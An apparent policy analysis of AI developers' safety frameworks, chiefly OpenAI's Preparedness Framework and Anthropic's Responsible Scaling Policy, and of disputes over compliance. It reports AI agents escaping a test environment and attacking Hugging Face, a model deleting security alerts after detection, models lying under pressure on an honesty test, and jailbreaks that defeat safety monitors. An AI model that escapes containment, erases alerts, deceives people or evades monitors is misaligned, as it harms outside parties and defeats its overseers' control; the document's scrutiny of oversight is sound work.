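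The jump from 31.1% to 84.6% also overstates the change, because the lower score is from the standard model without Deep Think's extra reasoning time. Still, a company that advertises a major upgrade can't easily claim that the model's performance hasn't materially increased.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model stayed below Google's early-warning level in four of five risk areas. In the fifth, cyberattacks, it passed the early-warning level, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the more serious critical level.

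The tests also showed why an old evaluation might not be enough. On a set of AI research tasks, the new model averaged 1.27 times the human score, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. The card doesn't date the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether Google finished them before February 12 and was merely slow to publish, or released the upgrade before doing the evaluation its framework required.

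### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published a draft framework for the Paris deadline, but it was mostly placeholders. The company released a fuller version in August 2025, six months late. According to Gallagher, this version ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

MASK separates lying from being wrong. The tester first asks the model a neutral question to find out what it treats as true, then gives it a reason to say something else, such as instructions to protect a company's reputation. A model that contradicts its earlier answer has lied. xAI used the result as a sign of how likely a model is to escape human control, reasoning that people can't supervise a system that deceives them. The limit was lenient, since a model could lie almost half the time under this kind of pressure and still pass.

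A week after publishing the limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9% on MASK. Drew reported the discrepancy in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, the same week that California's governor signed Senate Bill 53. xAI answered that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

This argument has some merit, since people don't usually ask a coding assistant for its views on contested facts, and a conversational test may reveal little about how it writes software. But the limit was meant to guard against loss of control, and Gallagher argues that this risk is, if anything, greater in a model that acts on its own. A coding assistant edits files and runs commands, often with nobody checking each step, and its user needs to be able to trust its report that the tests passed. If xAI thought MASK was unsuitable for coding models, it could have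 said so in the framework it had finished only a week before.

This is the closest of the three disputes to a plain breach, and it was the easiest for outsiders to assess because they could compare a score with a limit. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI may have begun to take its rule seriously, or it may have trained the model until it passed. Outsiders can't tell from a single score whether a model is more honest or has learned to do well on MASK.

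### Who did the checking

The governments that collected the commitments had little visible part in following up on them. The only change recorded on the UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was the addition of signatories on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, used the Midas Project's tracker to describe what had become of the commitments.

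The pledge produced documents, but journalists and nonprofits had to find out whether companies followed them. They had some success. Google published a 17-page account of its tests after weeks of press criticism, and ten months later it released the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, with framework results, at launch. The Midas Project now runs a dashboard, Watchtower, that records changes to company policies and suspected violations. The AI Safety Index has drawn attention to weakened commitments, including from Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

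Outside groups depend on what companies choose to release. The Midas Project could ask Google which model Deep Think was running on, but it couldn't inspect the model or demand the test dates. TIME learned when the British institute got Gemini 2.5 Pro only because a spokesperson chose to answer. Outsiders are also biased toward finding violations, since watchdogs exist to look for them and campaign groups need them. Nobody keeps a comparable record of when companies quietly delayed a model, so the known disputes can't show how often companies keep their promises.

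A nonprofit also cannot settle an argument about wording. Critics objected to Google's reading of "experimental" and xAI's exemption for coding models, and neither dispute was resolved. By the time the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denies, California's law was in force and the state attorney general had the power to act. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

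## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: safeguards applied, rules revised, wording disputed

OpenAI has one of the longest records of any company with a safety framework. It has rated models above its own thresholds and added safeguards in response, but it has also loosened some of its rules and argued with critics over what one table entry required. It released its first version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on December 18, five months after the White House commitments.

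The beta covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without human help. OpenAI would rate its models low, medium, high or critical in each area, with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or below. OpenAI also promised to test versions fine-tuned (trained further) for each kind of misuse, to find the worst an attacker could do with a model.

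### Advice without a veto

Under the beta, a Preparedness team ran the tests and reported monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members and can act without consulting them. OpenAI wrote in both versions of the framework that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Only the board can reverse leadership's decision.

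OpenAI illustrated the process with a hypothetical case. The team forecasts that a model in training will reach the critical risk level in cybersecurity within six months, the advisory group and the chief executive agree, and the company stops training until safeguards are ready. Something similar happened in 2026. But the example leaves out the difficult case, in which the advisory group wants to stop and the chief executive wants to launch. The chief executive's decision then stands unless the board overrules it.

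In an update on its voluntary commitments before the February 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described the group to governments as a source of "structured oversight and decision making". The process had probably placed little burden on the company by then. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release.

### ChatGPT Agent, the first "High" release

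That changed in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, its first release at that level, so the framework required tighter security and safeguards against misuse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), these safeguards included a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier flags content on the sensitive topic and a slower model then checks whether it is safe to show the user. OpenAI has also treated later models in the GPT-5 family as High in biology and applied the corresponding safeguards.

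This kind of monitoring burdens users when it blocks harmless answers. OpenAI later built a cybersecurity monitor to the same design. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, its slower model caught 88.8% of the answers it should have stopped, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged needed stopping, or about three false alarms for every correct flag. The rate in everyday use may be very different, but OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes block low-risk work to miss fewer dangerous requests. The company also pays to run the monitors.

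OpenAI gave its own product an unflattering rating and kept the safeguards on the models that followed, which is good evidence that it will bind itself to some extent. But the framework let it launch the product with safeguards, and a promise to add safeguards is much easier to keep than one to hold a product back.

### The April 2025 revision

The rules that applied to ChatGPT Agent came from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which had replaced the beta only three months earlier, on April 15.

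| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk areas | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | A rating of medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
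| Condition for further development | A rating of high or below with safeguards | No further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| What OpenAI tests | Versions fine-tuned for misuse | Versions that rarely refuse, with fine-tuning where it suits the planned access |
| Outside checks on test results | Independent audits | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" |
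| Safety drills | Recommended at least once a year | "Deprioritized" |
| Less careful rivals | No provision | Competitor clause |

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because the framework now covered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argued that persuasion needed society-wide solutions, and it kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning. According to Fortune (2025), critics objected that testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary.

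The new condition for release also has a sensible explanation. OpenAI had planned to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but came to regard that approach as "flawed". A model that refuses a test question may still answer a cleverer version of it, so it makes sense to attack each safeguard directly. But a rating of medium was at least a fixed threshold, though a rough one, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves more to the company's judgement. The same revision weakened the promise of outside audits that could have checked that judgement. OpenAI mentions the drills in its list of twelve key changes, but not those audits.

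Some of the changes made the rules stricter. Under the beta, a model could be rated critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any system could do. Version 2 lowered the threshold to "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for some models used only by OpenAI's staff, and this requirement led to the dispute in 2026.

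Critics also objected to the competitor clause. It applies if another developer releases or develops a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in that risk area, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
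- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI argues that its safeguards achieve less if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. If another company sells an unguarded model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen, a terrorist whom ChatGPT turns away can use that model instead. OpenAI's refusals would then mostly inconvenience honest biologists. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

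The clause could let the least careful developer set the standard. It is easy to be more protective than a company with no safeguards, and every developer with a similar clause could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than the worst developer's while truthfully claiming to have added little risk. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The most useful condition is that OpenAI must announce the change, since this would at least stop it from using the clause in secret.

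### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* predicted that the company's models would cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having crossed that threshold.

OpenAI had tested the model on hacking puzzles, on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and on multi-step attacks against simulated networks. The model completed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and was the first to reach OpenAI's pass marks on all three sets of tests. OpenAI considers reaching those marks necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Because OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model was High, it treated the model as High.

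The framework attached three main requirements to a High rating in cybersecurity:

- security controls, to keep thieves away from the model;
- safeguards against misuse, for external release;
- safeguards against misalignment, for "large-scale internal deployment".

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and tracked suspicious accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for Codex users, explains that the company sends high-risk traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. People who often do risky but legitimate work, such as testing a client's defences, must verify their identity to keep full access. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence, according to Fortune (2026).

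OpenAI knew before launch that these safeguards could be bypassed. Red teams spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the monitor on every request in a test set, and found six. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 tries at each. Unlike Heron's developer, OpenAI launched without fixing these weaknesses. It decided its other layers of protection were enough and promised to deal with the weaknesses later.

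As a safeguard against misalignment, OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this wouldn't be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". The framework requires the company to show in a Safeguards Report that its protections are good enough.

In a note in the same card, OpenAI explained why it believed it could go ahead. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long harmful operation without human direction. OpenAI didn't believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and it promised to clarify the wording in future versions of the framework.

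### Was the wording ambiguous?

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

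The critics have the better reading. The safeguards column of the framework's table requires protection against misalignment when a model is High in cybersecurity, with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear in a separate column on the danger, where OpenAI explains that a skilled and autonomous model could get past its test environments and monitoring. That explanation makes OpenAI's account of what it had intended believable, but the safeguards column sets the requirement.

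An appendix to the framework lists ways to show that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm, including the argument OpenAI wanted to make, that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. On the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the requirement by demonstrating low autonomy in a Safeguards Report, but OpenAI held that the requirement never applied and so it had nothing to demonstrate. The difference mattered because the company acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

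The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one suite of multi-stage attacks from Irregular, an AI security company. But in one of OpenAI's simulated networks, after the defences had detected it, the model found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system and deleted the alerts. The US government's testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI described its network results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". These findings don't prove that the model met the framework's demanding definition, but they are weak grounds for assuming that it didn't.

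In the terms used for Heron, OpenAI read its rule narrowly and promised to rewrite it later. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified the rule before the release, having had since at least November to do so.

### Nobody to ask before the launch

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had also broken California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of companies.

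Nobody outside OpenAI could settle the question before the launch. The company published the card, including the note about the wording, on the day it released the model. The disputed rule covered use inside OpenAI, which had already begun. The Safety Advisory Group had agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but OpenAI's leadership chooses the group's members. British and American government testers had early access to examine the model's abilities and safeguards, not to interpret OpenAI's framework. SB 53 doesn't require companies to get approval before a launch.

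The law may be even harder to apply to future disputes. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address its legal duties in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, including for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If regulators accept this division, OpenAI could depart from the Preparedness Framework in some respects without breaking the law.

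### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. KQED reported that hacking was part of the task OpenAI had set, but that escaping the test environment and attacking an outside company were not. Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI worked out only days later that its own tests were the source.

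This was close to the danger OpenAI had described when it explained why a High cyber model might need safeguards against misalignment. Even the critics' reading of the rule might not have prevented the attack, because the rule covers large-scale internal deployment and OpenAI could have argued that a test isn't a deployment. But monitoring was a weak point in both cases. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

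Calvin and Johnston went further and told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the attack seemed to meet the Critical threshold. If so, the framework required OpenAI to halt their development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has not given them that rating. On September 1, it announced that Astra was the first model it was designating as Critical. It says Astra had no part in the attack. One way a model can reach that level is by being able to plan and carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. Whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies depends on how novel it was and how well defended Hugging Face's servers were, and OpenAI again makes that judgement itself.

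The framework did seem to affect Astra's development. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had committed to pausing at Critical and reported that it had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which somewhat strengthens the case that the framework had an effect. But some training of Astra continued under stricter security, and the framework had never defined what a Critical standard of safeguards would be.

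OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 7, it concluded that Astra might be Critical. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the April 2025 version when it confirmed Astra's rating in September.

### California's lawsuit

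On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from practices he considers dangerous, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

OpenAI's public promises are central to the case. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He calls these statements misleading and the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

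That last accusation could include the Preparedness Framework, but Bonta doesn't name the framework in the complaint's opening paragraphs, which set out his case. The first page cites California's general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition statute lets the state rely on violations of other laws, so SB 53 could still play a part. But the core accusation is that the business allegedly told the public it was being careful when it wasn't, and that could be made against a company with no safety framework.

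OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the claims. If Bonta wins, companies will have a new reason to keep their safety promises, but also to make fewer of them.

The state has already obtained information that the Midas Project had no power to demand in February. Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of refusing, even under subpoena, to detail all the incidents it knows of.

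## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the end of its pause commitment

OpenAI's framework still contained a promise to halt development when the company concluded in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical. Anthropic had made the first promise of this kind in 2023 and withdrawn it six months before Astra. While the promise was in force, Anthropic's policy led to one of the clearest cases of a framework changing what a company did, so both sides of the debate about self-regulation can cite the policy's history as evidence.

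### Safety levels and a promise to pause

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs.

- ASL-1 was for models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level.
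- ASL-3 was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help.
- ASL-4 and above had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

By a catastrophe Anthropic meant something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each level came with stricter measures. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure its systems so that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights. It could release one only if world-class experts attacked the model's safeguards and failed to get seriously dangerous help. If Anthropic became able to build models before it could take the measures they required, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also committed to "manage our plans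 and finances to support a pause in model training".

Anthropic presented this promise to governments as a model for others. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Anthropic stressed that it was adopting the rules unilaterally, and hoped that other developers would follow in a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic hoped that other companies would treat the policy as a prototype and that regulators might learn from it.

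### The exceptions

Version 1.0 already included an exception to the pause commitment for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would first consult governments, and it would make its reasons public as far as possible. The exception did not cover ordinary competition. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not lower a model's safety level just because rivals' models were equally dangerous, since the fact that those models pose a risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

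Version 2.0, in October 2024, reversed that reasoning. Williams and Freund quote a new exception, also in a footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without "equivalent" ones. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. A competitor's weaker safeguards could now release Anthropic from its promise, and OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments had become conditional in principle.

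Anthropic could also change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group set up to represent the public interest in the company's decisions. Some readers noticed this flexibility early. One, reviewing *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* while OpenAI's framework was still in beta, called Anthropic's presentation of the policy "misleading in practice" because the policy didn't strictly require a pause.

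The company used this freedom several times before the big rewrite. When it published version 2.0, Anthropic listed the ways it had broken its own rules during the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area hadn't established the required safety margin. Few companies publish such a list, and none of these lapses sounds dangerous. But Anthropic responded to the late tests by doubling the interval between tests to six months, and it replaced the fixed safety margin with a looser requirement.

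Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't emerge in distinct groups, though it also added new thresholds for advanced weapons and AI research. Less than two months later, it applied ASL-3 for the first time, while the safeguards for ASL-4 were still largely undefined.

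### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 without having found that the model had crossed the capability threshold. Version 2.2 required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the later rewrite of the policy. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months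 later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that scan users' prompts and Claude's answers and block dangerous content. Vetted customers with a legitimate need, such as some researchers, could get exemptions. Anthropic also watched for signs of misuse and paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. It limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. The weights are very large files, so the limit meant a thief would need a long time to copy them and would be easier to catch.

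Anthropic hasn't put a figure on the cost of the safeguards. In its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0, it said only that it had managed them "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Karnofsky describes the work in more detail. Staff had to build the classifiers into every product, keep them cheap and fast, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide on exemptions, and get the partners that also sell Claude to run them too. Many of these staff had other priorities, and some had their own views about what was dangerous.

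Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. Researchers developed the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them, and a published goal gave the staff in charge a reason to press other departments to act. He is an interested witness, but his post is otherwise quite critical of the old policy, and he isn't sure the result was worth the effort. Anthropic also published a report on why it believed it met the standard. This comes close to showing a company binding itself, and there is some reason to think that Anthropic would have done less without the promise.

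The security half of the standard is weaker evidence. On May 14, days before the launch, Anthropic published version 2.2. Its one substantive change narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, by excluding all sophisticated insiders rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that a terrorist was much more likely to exploit a jailbreak than a stolen model, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as the rule was about to apply. Karnofsky writes that some staff had thought the goal included stopping skilled colleagues with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met the lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data.

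Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky describes any delay to the launch. Anthropic could keep its promise by adding safeguards to a product it then sold, as OpenAI could with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, the company replaced the whole document with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
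| Dropped | A promise not to train or deploy models without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Dropped | Higher safety levels, such as ASL-4, for future models | A recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" for safety |
| Dropped | Thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons, and a watch on cyberattacks | No provision |
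| Weakened | Protection of weights from state hackers, once a model dramatically speeds up AI research | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Weakened | A written safety case once a model can replace a junior AI researcher | A recommendation to the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| Kept | ASL-3 safeguards | The same or better, whatever competitors do |
| Kept | A responsible officer, anonymous reporting by staff, and a yearly outside check on procedures | The same |
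| Added | – | A Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and limited external review |

The main structural change is that Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks every developer should do. For example, to address the risk that a future model might help a well-funded team create a weapon worse than COVID-19, Anthropic plans to extend safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of request and advise policymakers on how to detect such an attack. But it recommends that the industry make models safe even from well-resourced attackers. That would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which is enough to resist theft by states. Anthropic will "strive to advance" this recommendation but won't commit to following it alone. A single table therefore shows how far the company's plans fall short of what it believes safety requires.

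Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which can compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when it has such a model, has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and it can't yet match them. Neither promise would apply if even one careless competitor were near the frontier. Karnofsky doesn't claim much for these promises, because a company rarely knows how good its competitors' safeguards are.

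Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones, but now begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals do. Anthropic has also promised to make a "significant effort" to adopt any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and that it could match at no greater cost, though this effort need not include delaying a model.

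The change is in some tension with the pause commitment Anthropic made in Seoul. However, the Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and Anthropic has done so at length.

Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal of nuclear and cyber risks and suggest that Anthropic may think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for cyberattacks six months later.

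### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and reviewers

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with more openness. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals, such as finding jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, or keeping central records of all its important AI development and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour. The company says these aren't "hard commitments", but it will grade its own progress and try not to lower a goal merely because it has missed it. By April 2, Anthropic had completed two goals: launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both were quick to achieve, and they are weak evidence of how it will treat goals that interfere with a product.

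Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, the report must estimate the overall danger and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which must also list what the company has done to encourage regulation. Williams and Freund consider the reports a real advance, particularly because they cover internal models.

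Anthropic must arrange an external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. People inside the company's governance decide whether that is so. The reviewer sees nearly everything and publishes an opinion, but can't block a release. Karnofsky explains that an unfair reviewer could do great damage because Anthropic couldn't discuss secret details in its defence, and that truly independent reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic employees have friends at the nonprofits that might do the job. He also admits that the threshold should ideally be lower, and that lack of time is part of the reason it isn't. Anthropic began pilot reviews before they were required.

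### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next five months, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). None of the revisions restored the pause commitment.

Version 3.1 (April 2) clarified what it means for AI to double the pace of AI research. It also stated that the company remains free to pause when the policy doesn't require it, which was already true. Version 3.2 (April 29) was the most useful of the four. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, so management no longer controls the process alone.

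In version 3.3, on May 26, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team. Now it must be able to substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. That seems harder to meet, although the weapon now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse.

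On July 8, version 3.4 changed the AI research threshold again. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress. Doubling is a demanding standard because if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from extra computing power and better methods, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic also decided that the doubling wouldn't count if AI merely offset a slowdown elsewhere, leaving overall progress level. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The definition matters because the same threshold triggers external review and both promises to delay.

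The same version of the policy reduced the number of employees who must see the full Risk Report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Other staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. It had earlier described wide access as a check, since employees could object if the public version omitted too much. But Anthropic must now tell the public, in general terms, when it has left something out.

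### Two reasons for dropping the promise

Anthropic's official reason for ending the commitment is a collective action problem, in which each company does what makes sense for itself and all end up worse off. Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so a pause by one could make things worse. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

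The higher levels of the old policy would have made a pause hard to avoid. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach thresholds that required protection against state hackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without a pause, possibly for years. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that the highest level of security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company had expected governments to be helping by this stage, but politicians had turned towards economic competition. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 so that it would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

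Karnofsky gives more weight to the promise's effect on the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, at enormous cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he didn't want to keep working under that pressure.

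Anthropic's old policy required a written case that risks were under control for any model that could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that the judgement was becoming harder and "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

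Karnofsky's account is valuable because companies seldom admit to this kind of pressure. But removing the consequence of crossing a threshold is only one way to relieve it. Another is to have an outside party decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, as outside accountants audit a company's books. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties judged every developer's safety arguments. Under version 3.0 it still makes that judgement itself, though it has less to lose by judging honestly.

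### The race as a two-company game

The collective action argument is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, have each built a model that still lacks adequate safeguards. Each can pause or proceed. If both pause, they stay level and the world is safer, which is worth 4 to each. If only one proceeds, it wins the market and scores 5, while the other scores 1. If both proceed, they share the market and the danger, and score 2 each. In the table, Alder's score comes first.

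| | Birch pauses | Birch proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Alder proceeds | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch pauses, Alder gets 4 for pausing and 5 for proceeding. If Birch proceeds, Alder gets 1 for pausing and 2 for proceeding. Alder therefore gains a point by proceeding whatever Birch does, and Birch can reason in the same way. Both proceed and score 2, although each would have scored 4 if both had paused.

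Now suppose that a law takes 3 points from any company that proceeds.

| | Birch pauses | Birch proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Alder proceeds | 2, 1 | −1, −1 |

Proceeding now gives Alder 2 instead of 4 if Birch pauses, and −1 instead of 1 if Birch doesn't. Pausing is better either way, so both companies pause, score 4 and avoid the penalty. With these scores, any penalty greater than 1 would be enough.

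A public promise can also act as a penalty, because breaking it is embarrassing, but only for the company that made it. If Alder alone loses 3 points by proceeding, Alder pauses and scores 1, while Birch proceeds and scores 5. Anthropic made essentially this complaint about its old policy.

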